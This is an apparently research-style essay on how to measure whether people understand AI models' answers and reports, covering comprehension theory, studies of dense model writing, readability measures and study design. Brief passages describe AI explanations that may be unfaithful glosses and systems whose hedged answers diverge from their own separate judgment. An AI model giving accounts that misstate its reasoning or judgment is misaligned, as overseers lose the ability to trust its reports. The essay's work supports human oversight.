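# Measuring whether people understand what an AI model says

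## What it means to understand a model's answer

A person understands an AI model's answer when they can correctly say what it means. To test this, researchers can borrow a method from the study of reading. People read an output (anything a model writes for a person) and give their own account of it, and a scorer compares that account with the original. The reader's comprehension accuracy is how closely the two match. A correct answer is of little use to a reader who misunderstands it, and models now write many long, technical answers that people act on.

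Take an invented case. A company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out a task of many steps on its own, to write a script that compares incoming invoices with purchase orders before the company pays them. The agent finishes and sends the manager in charge a short report:

> The script matched all 400 test invoices to their purchase orders. Foreign-currency invoices pass through unmatched. I recommend switching the script on at all offices on Monday.

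The manager reads quickly, takes "pass through" to mean that the foreign-currency invoices passed too, and approves. Everything the agent wrote was true, but "pass through" here means that the script never compares those invoices with anything.

Professionals make mistakes like this with working prototypes. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses and shift planners studied forecasts surrounded by a band whose width showed how uncertain the forecast was. When asked to pick the most uncertain days, their typical mistake was to choose the days where the band was highest rather than widest. They kept making it after reading a note that explained how to read the band. The parallel is loose, since they had a chart and the manager had prose, but in both cases people misread the part that should have made them careful.

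### Understanding, checking, trusting and faithfulness

The manager failed to understand the report. Suppose the agent had been wrong, and the script did match foreign-currency invoices. A reader who took the report to mean that the script did not match them would still have understood the report. Below, a summary is accurate if it matches what the model said, whether or not the model was right. Otherwise, a test could not distinguish people who misread a correct answer from people who understood a wrong one.

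Checking is a different activity. Here it would mean running the script on an invoice in euros and watching what happens. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that slipped past the automated checks, and sometimes code that visibly failed. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the problem, and those are failures of checking. Others had the evidence on screen and misinterpreted it, which is closer to the manager's trouble. (It is also possible to check some results without understanding them.)

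People can trust an answer without reading it. The manager might have approved because the agent had done well for months. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one regular user of AI described this kind of trust: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Even when people do read, their trust doesn't reliably reflect their understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats trust and understanding as distinct, since an explanation can raise someone's trust in a system without helping them understand how it works. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, reviews experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

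Understanding an answer can also mean knowing how the model reached it. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what produced the output. Lumbroso gives the example of an agent that reports having resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That report could be a true account or a gloss that discourages further questions, and a reader who understands it perfectly cannot tell which. People's own sense of whether an explanation shows how the model reached its answer does not help much. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated explanations on this question. They gave the lowest ratings to reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, which they found helpful in only 56.5% of responses. They gave the highest ratings to after-the-fact explanations that had played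 no part in producing the answer.

A model's answer can differ from its judgment even when nobody asks for an explanation. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined how six AI systems reported whether earlier work had already settled a research question. The systems often hedged about questions that they classed as open in a separate judgment. The researchers then rebuilt the answers from a template that put the separate judgment first. For one system, Astra, the share of answers that reported the question as open rose from 8% to 95% on questions from newly accepted papers. Even someone who understood the original answers perfectly would have come away with the hedge rather than the system's separate judgment.

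A reader can score well on a comprehension test while believing a false answer or having no idea where the answer came from.

### Three levels of comprehension

Even understanding in this narrow sense has several levels. The psychologist Walter Kintsch and the linguist Teun van Dijk developed the standard account in the 1970s and 1980s. According to *Discourse Comprehension* (Graesser, Millis and Zwaan, 1997), most psychologists in the field adopt van Dijk and Kintsch's 1983 distinction between the surface code, the textbase and the situation model.

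The surface code is the exact wording. The textbase is the set of claims the text makes and the links between them, apart from the wording. Its units are propositions, each made of a predicate and the things it applies to, such as "match (script, test invoices, purchase orders)". Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, proposed that readers join propositions chiefly by spotting shared elements, so that a claim about A and B connects with a claim about B and C. Readers take in a few propositions at a time and hold a handful of earlier ones in short-term memory. If a new claim shares nothing with those, they have to search back through the text or infer a missing link, and both take effort. In the agent's report, readers have to connect the "it" in the last sentence to "the script", which appears before the foreign-currency sentence. Making this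 kind of connection is easy in a three-sentence report but much harder in one of forty sentences.

The situation model is the reader's picture of what the text is about. Readers build it by combining the text with what they already know, which for the invoice report includes why a company matches invoices.

| What the reader has grasped | What they can do with the invoice report | What remains out of reach |
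|---|---|---|
| The wording | Repeat that foreign-currency invoices "pass through unmatched" and find the sentence again | Put the sentence another way, or notice when a paraphrase changes its meaning |
| The claims and their links (textbase) | State that the script does not compare foreign-currency invoices with purchase orders, and that the agent still recommends it for every office | Say what happens if the Lyon office receives the same bill twice |
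| The situation | Predict that nothing in the script would stop the company paying that bill twice; work out that none of the 400 test invoices was in a foreign currency, since all of them matched | Know whether the report is true |

The manager remembers the wording well enough, but the textbase contains a false claim, and every prediction the manager bases on that claim will also be wrong.

Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, make the same point with a school text on the heart. According to the text, blood flows from the upper chambers to the lower ones through valves, which open in one direction like trapdoors. A reader who has only a correct textbase could recite this and report that it concerns valves, but could not draw correct inferences about how the heart works. They hold that such a reader does not really understand the text.

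Experimental evidence supports treating the levels as separate. In one method that Graesser and colleagues describe, people read a text and then judge four kinds of test sentence: an original sentence (a), a paraphrase of it (b), a plausible inference about the situation (c) and a false statement (d). Subtracting the results gives a measure of each level: a − b for the wording, b − c for the textbase and c − d for the situation model. Memory for the wording faded quickly, memory for the textbase more slowly, and memory for the situation very slowly.

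In a study by McNamara and colleagues, which Graesser and colleagues also report, students read a technical text about the heart, either in a plain version or in a more coherent one with added connectives, headings and topic sentences. Students who knew little about the heart did better with the more coherent version on every measure. Those who knew a lot recalled slightly more of it but did worse on questions that required reasoning. Graesser and colleagues suggest that a text which lays everything out can give knowledgeable readers the illusion that they have understood it. Some researchers don't accept the textbase as a separate level and think that words and syntax cue the situation model directly, but on either theory, some people can state a text's claims and cannot use them.

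### Why a summary is a natural test

Kintsch and van Dijk's 1978 model also describes how readers reduce a text to its gist. They delete propositions that nothing later depends on, replace several specific claims with a general one, and replace a run of events with the larger event they make up (paying, for example, becomes part of shopping). A written summary records the result. If the manager had written "the script works and the agent wants it on everywhere", a scorer would see that the qualification was missing, while "it works, on foreign invoices too" would show that the manager had replaced it with a false claim. Sending either summary back to the agent before Monday would have exposed the misunderstanding.

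In the same theory, the reader's goals determine which propositions are relevant, so an accountant and a programmer can legitimately write different summaries of the same report. A fair test therefore has to specify what the summary is for. Summaries draw mostly on the textbase, and someone can produce a decent one by rote, so testing the situation model also requires questions about consequences.

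Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, expect even more of people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI. They start from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that understanding is a commitment to a linked body of information that is grounded in fact and lets a person draw nontrivial inferences. They say a decision-maker should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. Challenging and revising go beyond comprehension as used here, since challenging a safety argument means asking whether it is true. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all five abilities but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

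What a reader needs to understand depends on the type of output. For an ordinary answer, the reader needs to know the conclusion and its conditions. For an agent's report, the reader needs to know what the agent did and what it left undone. Someone who understands an explanation of code can predict what the program will do with a new input. Understanding a proof is harder to define, because a reader can follow every step and still not see why the theorem holds. Reasoning traces may not be faithful, so a reader can summarize one correctly and still be wrong about what drove the answer.

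Difficulty is also not a fixed property of the text. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analyzed more than 84,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health, looking for places where users repeated a request or asked for clarification. Length and vocabulary had no constant relationship with these signs of trouble. Varied vocabulary went with less repeated prompting when responses were short, but this difference shrank as responses got longer. What users were trying to do also mattered. These signs are indirect, since a user who misreads an answer and is happy with it, like the manager, has no reason to repeat the request or ask for clarification.

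### Capability scores

One of the main questions about comprehension is whether it changes as models improve. Improvement can be measured with a capability score, which is a model's overall result on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) or on an index that combines several benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI, for example, combines 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. One number can summarize so many because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73.

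The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

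This index uses only models' benchmark results, so it contains no information about readers. A second index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, comes slightly closer. It is a weighted average of nine evaluations, and one of them, with a weight of 15%, partly rewards presentation, since AI judges compare two pieces of work and choose the more professionally presented one. The index does not test whether a person could say what either piece means.

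Comprehension could therefore fall, stay level or rise as models score higher. It might fall because training often rewards correct answers without rewarding clarity. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) favor this explanation for the difficult wording they find in recent models. Comprehension might also fall because people bring harder problems to stronger models. If people kept asking the same questions, it might stay level, since a better model's correct answer to an easy question need not be more complicated. It might rise if developers train models to write clearly or if stronger models get better at inferring what a reader doesn't know. Clark and colleagues found fewer of their difficult features in Claude Opus 5.5 than in its predecessor, Opus 5. A study that gives every model the same questions can reach a different result from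 one that gives stronger models harder questions.

### Why supervision depends on comprehension

Companies and lawmakers count on people to catch AI systems' mistakes. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its capabilities and limitations, but is vague about how much they must understand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists interpreting outputs among the abilities the Act expects of overseers, but adds that such frameworks barely address whether anyone can realistically do this at each decision, since agents act faster than people can meaningfully review. Lumbroso points out that if the rule requires only a yes or a no, someone who understands nothing about the output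 can satisfy it.

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". They propose that independent auditors question AI laboratory staff, with no AI help available, about work the staff have accepted from AI. If nobody can explain the work, its development would pause. They also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight well before any single output is too difficult for an expert to understand. If they are right, a test that gives people ample time with one report will overstate how well people supervise AI.

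How much a supervisor has to understand is debatable. Lumbroso describes having AI collaborators build an entire mobile application without needing to read the programming language they used. The collaborators gave reasons for every choice and sent screenshots, and Lumbroso tried each thing users were supposed to be able to do. This is one self-reported episode, offered as an illustration, and the approach worked only because the reasons were readable. Lumbroso could verify the reasons that concerned the application's purpose, but could only read and dispute the reasons behind the code. Someone else would have had to verify those.

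## Choosing outputs and measuring how complex they are

The choice of outputs limits what a comprehension test can measure. If every output answers an easy question, readers will do well whichever model wrote it. If the newest model's outputs all come from its hardest tasks, readers may do badly, and researchers won't know whether the writing or the task was responsible. Researchers therefore need to identify and measure the properties that make an output hard to understand, and collect outputs in which the model and the task vary independently.

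### How recent models write

The evidence that outputs have changed comes mainly from Clark and colleagues, who collected text from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small versions of the open models Llama and Olmo at different stages of training.

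All the models in a given setting received the same opening prompts. Twelve models chatted for up to twelve turns about ten everyday topics, such as getting a first dog, with another AI model playing the user. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five real code repositories and discussed their fixes with a simulated owner. All 14 models wrote ten essays for each of seven school assignments. In the chats and coding sessions, the researchers analyzed only the last text a model wrote before handing control back to the user, because a person is most likely to read that text.

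They counted features that earlier experiments on reading had connected with extra effort:

| Feature | Example from a model | Why it can slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word combinations | "verified red against the original" | People read words faster when they can predict them |
| Long dependencies (distance between words that belong together) | "A cat who can always get up and away is" | The reader has to hold "cat" in memory until "is" arrives |
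| Object relative clauses without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | The object comes before its verb, which is an unusual order in English |
| Stacked nouns | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which noun modifies which |
| Verbs made from nouns | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify a familiar word |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use the difference between living and lifeless things to work out who did what |

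Long sentences have longer dependencies simply because they have more words. To keep a model from scoring high just by writing long sentences, Clark and colleagues sorted sentences into five length bands and gave each band the same weight for every model.

Some of the counts are broader than the examples in the table suggest. The count of verbs made from nouns also includes "mirrors" and "pooling", and the count of relative clauses includes "the cell phone policy you are considering". Few readers would stumble over any of these. "Calendar it" might make someone pause, but it is counted the same way as "mirrors".

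As human comparison texts, the researchers used film and television subtitles for the chats, posts from the question site Stack Exchange for the coding sessions, and 2,934 student essays that graders had given 5 or 6 points out of 6. All nine larger models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs for living things. In conversation, most also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that". The human texts are imperfect matches because subtitles are scripted speech and the students were in grades 6 to 12. The findings on rare combinations and lifeless subjects rest on the essays alone, so a comparison with reports by professional engineers might give different results.

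A second comparison needs no human text. Clark and colleagues used a translation model to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English. This should change the wording but keep the meaning, so if a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have avoided it. Rare word combinations became less common for nearly all the larger models in all three settings, and verbs made from nouns and inanimate subjects mostly did too. Relative clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models had been leaving the word out where it was optional.

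Machine translation flattens almost any text, so the translator may account for some of the change. Among the small models, though, text from the Llama models and the basic Olmo model changed much less when passed through the same translator. Within the Olmo family, the changes were larger for the version trained to follow instructions than for the basic model, and larger still for the version trained to reason. The translator alone cannot explain that pattern. The Olmo comparison is also the closest the study comes to showing how the style develops during training.

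The effects were smaller in the essays than in the chats and coding sessions. In essays, dependencies stayed the same length or grew slightly after translation, and stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. The researchers suspect that the habits build up over many turns. If they are right, a comprehension test that uses only single-turn answers would miss the worst cases.

The comparison between Claude Opus 5 and its stronger successor, Opus 5.5, is the most useful for studying capability. Opus 5.5 scored lower for difficulty of wording in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in three settings), and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. A more capable model therefore does not necessarily use more difficult wording.

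Clark and colleagues did not test readers. The evidence linking each feature to reading effort comes from experiments on other texts, which often used single sentences and often measured reading speed. A reader can slow down at "calendar it" and still understand it. Clark and colleagues also note that people may get used to the style as they read more of it. Their study shows that recent models write in ways that could make comprehension harder, but not how often readers misunderstand.

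### Can pressure to be brief cause this style?

Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards models for packing information tightly. To test whether such pressure could change a model's grammar, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. A correct, well-formed sentence earned a reward of 1, minus a penalty λ for each token (a word or piece of a word). For most of the events, English has a longer and a shorter wording with the same meaning, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". Both wordings were correct, so only the penalty favored the shorter one.

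In half of the runs, a second term with strength β held the model close to its original habits. The best policy under both pressures follows a simple rule. If the short sentence saves Δ tokens, then training multiplies the odds of choosing it by

$$e^{\lambda \Delta / \beta}$$

Suppose a model starts out using both forms equally often, β is 0.04, and the short form saves one token. A penalty of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the short form by about 1.3, so the model should use it 56% of the time. A penalty of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 12, which gives 92%. Without the second term, only the length of training limits the shift.

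The trained models behaved roughly as this predicts. With the restraint, they moved gradually toward short forms as the penalty grew. Without it, any penalty pushed their preference for the short form above 98% on both constructions in which "that" is optional. In control runs with neither a penalty nor a restraint, that preference ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. Training alone therefore made the models' habits unstable, and the penalty moved them consistently toward the short form.

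The models seem to have learned to leave out "that" more than they learned to be brief. They also began to drop "that" in constructions they had not practiced, such as "was sure (that) the door was locked". On four unrelated choices, the only shift was toward "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house", and it appeared only without the restraint. The models did not start to prefer "to" over "in order to", or active sentences over longer passive ones. On the fourth choice, the original model already chose "all the cookies" over "all of the cookies" almost every time.

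The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model's grammar less like people's even when nobody asks for terse writing. It doesn't show that AI companies' training has had this effect, and it didn't test whether a penalty leads to stacked nouns or to verbs like "calendar". Dense wording can also occur in long answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in *Prompting best practices* that Opus 5's answers can run long by default, and Opus 5 was the only model whose coding sessions reached Clark and colleagues' cap on total text. Yet it used more of the difficult features than the more concise Opus 5.5. If pressure for brevity did produce Opus 5's style, that pressure probably acted on something other than the length of the model's final answers.

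### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes similar problems. (The two are the same underlying model, with more safeguards on Fable 5.) Anthropic collected comments from employees and outsiders who had tried early versions, and one of the main themes was "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places", along with less explanation of ongoing work. These comments were casual, with no count of how many people made them, and Anthropic adds that not all the feedback agrees with its measurements.

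More of the system card concerns reasoning traces, which are separate from the model's answers. Anthropic found Fable 5's traces somewhat denser than those of earlier models, with more jargon and, on rare occasions, passages that were almost completely illegible. The worst cases came from a card puzzle used in training, where the model began in ordinary English and drifted into invented terms, strings of arrows and emojis. It usually returned to more normal language shortly before it replied to a person. A separate audit gave the model a higher score for illegible reasoning than three earlier Claude models, but an AI judge assigned those scores. The strongest evidence of illegibility in the system card concerns text that most users never see, so it doesn't show that Fable 5's answers are illegible.

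The traces can still affect the answers. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for customers, the model can produce text that is hard to follow after long work with many tool calls, with chains of arrows in place of sentences, deep technical detail, and references to reasoning the user never saw. The guide suggests a prompt instruction that tells the model to write its final summary for someone who has seen none of the work, spell out terms, drop labels it made up along the way, and choose clarity over brevity when it can't have both.

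Later models differ again. Fable 5.1 became generally available on September 1, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), less than three months after Fable 5. Anthropic says customers need different advice for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 on several subjects, including formatting and writing density. It also says Fable 5.1 tends to write few progress updates during long stretches of tool use. Someone who gets no updates has to learn everything from the final report, so fewer updates could make that report harder to understand even if its wording stayed the same.

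Anthropic claims on its product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, that the model "communicates more clearly", puts what matters first and avoids jargon. It offers no measurements, but Clark and colleagues' counts are consistent with the claim. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 performs as well as Fable 5.1 on most work and uses fewer tokens per task than Opus 5. Anthropic has a commercial interest in calling the model's writing clear, and the independent evidence covers only the wording.

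The test should include final reports from long sessions, since that is where Anthropic sees the problem. Readers should get everything a real user would have seen before each report and nothing more, because a reference to hidden reasoning confuses only people who haven't seen that reasoning. Reasoning traces need a separate test. The researcher should also record the exact model version, its instructions and its effort setting (which controls how much work the model puts into a task). Otherwise, a result for "Claude" would mix models that write quite differently.

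### Which measures predict difficulty?

The features that Clark and colleagues counted describe wording and sentence structure. An output can also be demanding because it is long, contains many linked claims, uses specialist terms or assumes knowledge the reader lacks. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) studied 16 people, most with scientific backgrounds, as they explored unfamiliar topics using a chat interface with a slider for complexity. When they moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter text.

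The broadest comparison of measures is *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), which computed more than 20 measures on five collections of English texts and checked how well each one matched the difficulty levels that people had assigned. It used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on whether the measure puts each pair of texts in the same order as people do. A value of 1 means it always does, and 0 means it does no better than chance. If there are no ties, a value of 0.4 means the measure orders 70% of pairs correctly.

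| Measure | Lowest and highest match across the five collections | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.06 to 0.46 | A helpful explanation makes a text longer |
| Average sentence length | −0.15 to 0.40 | Short sentences can contain difficult ideas |
| Number of difficult words | 0.26 to 0.48 | Misses everyday words with a technical meaning |
| Flesch Reading Ease formula | 0.32 to 0.58 | Ignores meaning and word order |
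| Difficulty rating by an AI model, 0 to 100 | 0.52 to 0.68 | Gives no reason for the rating |

*(Values from Belem and colleagues, with signs adjusted so that a positive number means the measure agrees with people.)*

Length is the easiest property to measure and one of the least dependable. Belem and colleagues found its best match, 0.46, on explanations written by the model GPT-4, and they link this to GPT-4 writing more for advanced readers. On comparable explanations that people had put together, the match fell to 0.15. Length can even rise as complexity falls. Panigrahi and August found responses that grew longer while their jargon and number of facts fell, because the model used the extra words to explain.

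Sentence length is not a much better measure of complexity. In summaries of scientific papers, the more complex versions had slightly shorter sentences, if anything. Sentence structure may still matter, because two sentences of equal length can differ greatly in how far apart their connected words are. Clark and colleagues' dependency measure captures this difference, but nobody has yet tested it against how well readers understand AI outputs.

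Readability formulas combine a few such counts. The Flesch Reading Ease score, on which higher means easier, is

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The sentence that misled the manager in the invoice example was "Foreign-currency invoices pass through unmatched." It has 6 words and 12 syllables, counting "foreign-currency" as two words, so it scores 31.5. A version that is hard to misread would be "The script never compares foreign-currency invoices with their corresponding purchase orders." That sentence has 12 words and 24 syllables and scores 25.5, so the formula rates it as harder to read than the original even though its meaning is clearer.

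A count of difficult words ranked better on average across the five collections than any readability formula. On four of the five, at least one simple count did as well as or better than popular formulas such as Flesch's. Panigrahi and August left the Flesch score out of their main analysis because earlier research had found it unreliable. They measured jargon as the percentage of words not on the Dale-Chall list of 3,000 English words that most people know. This is a reasonable measure for comparing many texts at once, but it would have missed the problem in the invoice report because "pass" and "through" are everyday words.

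Counting claims comes closer to measuring what a reader has to keep track of. Panigrahi and August used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to split each response into independent facts, and checked a sample of 25 by hand. This count leaves out the links between facts. A researcher can add them by noting which earlier claims each claim relies on, then recording the number of links and the longest chain. The invoice report has only a handful of claims, but the agent never states the most important link, which is that the limitation on foreign currency undermines the recommendation to use the script everywhere. It makes sense to count unstated links separately, since the reader has to supply them. Belem and colleagues did not test any count of claims or links, so it is unknown how well these counts predict difficulty.

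The knowledge an output assumes is the hardest property to measure and may be among the most important. Belem and colleagues examined the reasons people had given for judging 90 AI explanations to be at elementary, high school or graduate level. Wording was the most common reason, but for the two higher levels people also often mentioned when in their education someone would meet the topic. The researchers also compared human judgments with the scores of two rating models. Scores from a model trained to rate how much expertise a text demands correlated with the human judgments at 0.40 to 0.67, while scores from a model trained to rate clarity and coherence had almost no relationship with them. The researchers think this is because nearly all the texts were already clear and grammatical, so only the demand for expertise separated them. Outputs from current models are probably just as uniformly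 clear. For a particular test, a researcher can list the terms and facts that an output uses without explaining, then check whether the intended readers know them.

AI models that rate difficulty directly did best overall, but their ratings were far from perfect. One version marked texts down for containing numbers and names, and on a set of school science texts, 81% of its scores fell on three values. A rating also doesn't help a researcher work out what to change.

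Another limitation of all the values in the table is that they compare the measures with assigned levels, which are people's judgments in some collections and the school grade or audience the writer had in mind in others. A measure could match these levels well and still fail to predict who will misunderstand an output. Until someone tests whether the measures predict misunderstanding, it seems best to report words, difficult words, claims and links, and unexplained terms separately, because a combined score would hide which of them changed.

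Outputs requested at five levels of complexity still need to be measured, because models don't reliably produce the levels requested. Panigrahi and August tested this with 98 scientific questions and recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, naming audiences that ranged from a college student to a senior researcher. The best model on jargon, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased it at every step for only 46% of the questions. The corresponding figure for information was 33%. Between the two highest levels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased jargon in 55% of cases, barely more often than chance. The models were much more consistent about length, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote more at every step for 99% of the questions. A researcher who relied on the requested levels could therefore mistake the effect of length for the effect of complexity.

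### Varying the model and the task separately

If people understand stronger models' outputs less well in real use, the stronger models may be writing less clearly, but people also give them harder work. Anthropic, for example, advises Fable 5 customers to begin with a task harder than any they would have given earlier models. A report on a week of difficult engineering would be demanding to read even if it were very well written.

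Clark and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, which makes their comparison between models fair. But they did not sort their tasks by difficulty, so their results can't show whether the gap between models widens as the work gets harder. Testing that requires every model to attempt tasks at several levels of difficulty.

A study could use three models and four levels of difficulty. Models A, B and C are in order of increasing capability score. All the tasks concern the same company's payments software, to keep the necessary background as constant as possible. The researcher defines a task's difficulty as the time a skilled programmer would need without AI, and estimates it before giving the task to any model. A five-minute task might be to count the invoices without a purchase order, and an hour-long one to handle partial deliveries. Finding out why the company sometimes pays a bill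 twice could take half a day, and getting two offices' incompatible systems to work together could take two days. With five tasks at each level, the three models produce 60 reports.

The percentages below are invented. Each is the average comprehension accuracy of people who read the reports in that cell:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 92% | 91% | 92% |
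| One hour | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| Half a day | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| Two days | 62% | 56% | 47% |

Each row compares the models on the same tasks. On one-hour tasks, accuracy falls by 4 points from A to C. The reports describe solutions to the same problems, so the fall must come from how the models solve them and what they write about the solution. Each column shows how accuracy changes with the task for a single model, and on model A's reports it falls from 92% to 62%.

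The gap between A and C also grows, from nothing on five-minute tasks to 15 points on two-day tasks. Statisticians call this an interaction. In this example, understanding falls faster for model C's reports than for model A's as the work gets more difficult. Researchers who used only short tasks would conclude that capability makes no difference.

Suppose that in practice people give A one-hour tasks, B half-day tasks and C two-day tasks. A researcher studying real use would see accuracy of 86%, 72% and 47%, and might attribute the whole 39-point drop to the stronger models. The model accounts for 4 points if all the tasks take one hour, and 15 if they all take two days. Because the model's effect depends on task length, no single number gives its share of the drop, and the researcher should report both. The full 39 points still matter to anyone who supervises these systems, since that is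 the decline they would experience.

If model C wrote twice as much as the other models, readers might do worse because they got tired, and matching the reports for length rules this out. It is safer to have each model write several reports at its natural length and select those within a common range, such as 250 to 350 words, than to tell every model to write 300 words. A two-day task gives a model more to report, and a strict limit may force it into the compressed writing that Clark and colleagues describe. Matched reports only show how hard the models' writing is for a given amount of text. Real users get unmatched reports, so a second set that isn't selected for length is also worth testing.

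Reports also need to be matched on correctness, because a wrong report may contradict itself, and a knowledgeable reader may unconsciously correct it. That reader would lose points, since a summary is scored on whether it matches the report, not on whether it is true. Accuracy may also go together with how useful an answer is to weaker AI models, which matters when these stand in for human readers. With software tasks, the researcher can test the code and keep only the reports that correctly describe working solutions.

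The bottom left cell of the table may be hard to fill, because Model A might solve a two-day task once in twenty attempts, or never. If the researcher keeps only the tasks that all three models can solve, the "two-day" row will consist of unusually easy two-day tasks, and the differences between rows will look smaller than they are. Leaving the cell empty is better. The researcher can still compare B with C on the hardest tasks and all three models on the rest, and should report how many attempts each model needed.

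The table has another weakness that more tasks cannot fix, which is that models A, B and C differ in writing style as well as capability. A company can also change a model's style from one release to the next, as the move from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests. With only one model at each level of capability, nobody can separate the effects of capability from those of style. Adding models from other developers at each level would help. So would running a single model at several effort settings, which Anthropic describes as the main control for trading intelligence against speed and cost, because this changes how well the model performs without changing its training. However, effort may also affect style, since Anthropic notes that Fable 5 may elaborate more than a task needs at high effort.

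Collecting the outputs is the cheap part. Clark and colleagues spent $251 on API charges for their whole collection, including failed and trial runs, so a researcher can afford to generate far more reports than people will read and choose the ones that match.

Finally, a difficult task doesn't always lead to a complicated report. Two days of searching for a bug may end in one changed line and a two-sentence explanation. The researcher therefore has to measure the words, claims, links and unexplained terms in each finished report. If model C's reports on two-day tasks contain many more claims than model A's at the same length, the 15-point gap may come from the amount of content. If the number of claims is equal but C uses more unexplained terms, the wording is the most likely cause, and the researcher can check this by rewriting the reports in plainer language and testing them again.

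## Choosing readers and asking them what the output says

Once researchers have a matched set of outputs, they need people to read them and a way to test how those readers interpret them. The same reader can pass one test and fail another. The manager who approved the invoice script could have passed a recall test by repeating the sentence about foreign currency, but a question about one bill in Swiss francs would have exposed the mistake.

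### Ways to draw out what a reader understood

Researchers can choose from at least six tasks, and a reader can pass any of them without understanding the output.

| Task | What the reader of the invoice report does | Level it mainly tests | How someone could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Writes down everything they remember once the report is gone | Textbase, plus some wording | Repeats remembered phrases |
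| Summary with the report in view | Tells a colleague what the report says | Textbase | Rewords the sentences one by one |
| Teach-back | Explains the report to someone who corrects mistakes and asks again | Textbase, or the situation if the listener probes | Repeats the correction |
| Short-answer questions | Answers "Which invoices does the script not compare?" | Textbase | Finds the right sentence and copies it, or takes a hint from the question |
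| Multiple-choice questions | Picks one of four statements about foreign-currency invoices | Wording or textbase, depending on the options | Guesses, or rules out options that sound wrong |
| Predicting a new case | Says what the script will do with a Swiss bill for the wrong amount | Situation model | Already knows how such scripts usually behave |

Free recall depends on memory as well as understanding. According to Graesser and Zwaan, readers usually retain the exact wording of only the most recent clause, so what they write after the text is gone mostly reflects its meaning. In one task in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), people have three minutes to read a passage, then answer ten questions about it after it disappears. Someone who understood the invoice report but forgot the number of test invoices would lose points on such a test. The manager can reopen the report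 at any time before Monday, so a summary written with the report in view is closer to the real situation. Recall is better suited to things people read once and act on later.

Teach-back comes from medicine. A clinician explains something, asks the patient to say it back in their own words, then corrects any mistakes and asks again, repeating this as needed. There is no standard definition, so the details vary. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends that the clinician begin with a "framing statement" to make clear that the purpose is good communication, which may spare the patient some embarrassment. Mahmoodi (2025), in *Empowering patients through effective communication*, likewise describes teach-back as a respectful check rather than a test of the patient. Researchers can similarly tell readers that the study is testing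 the text, not them.

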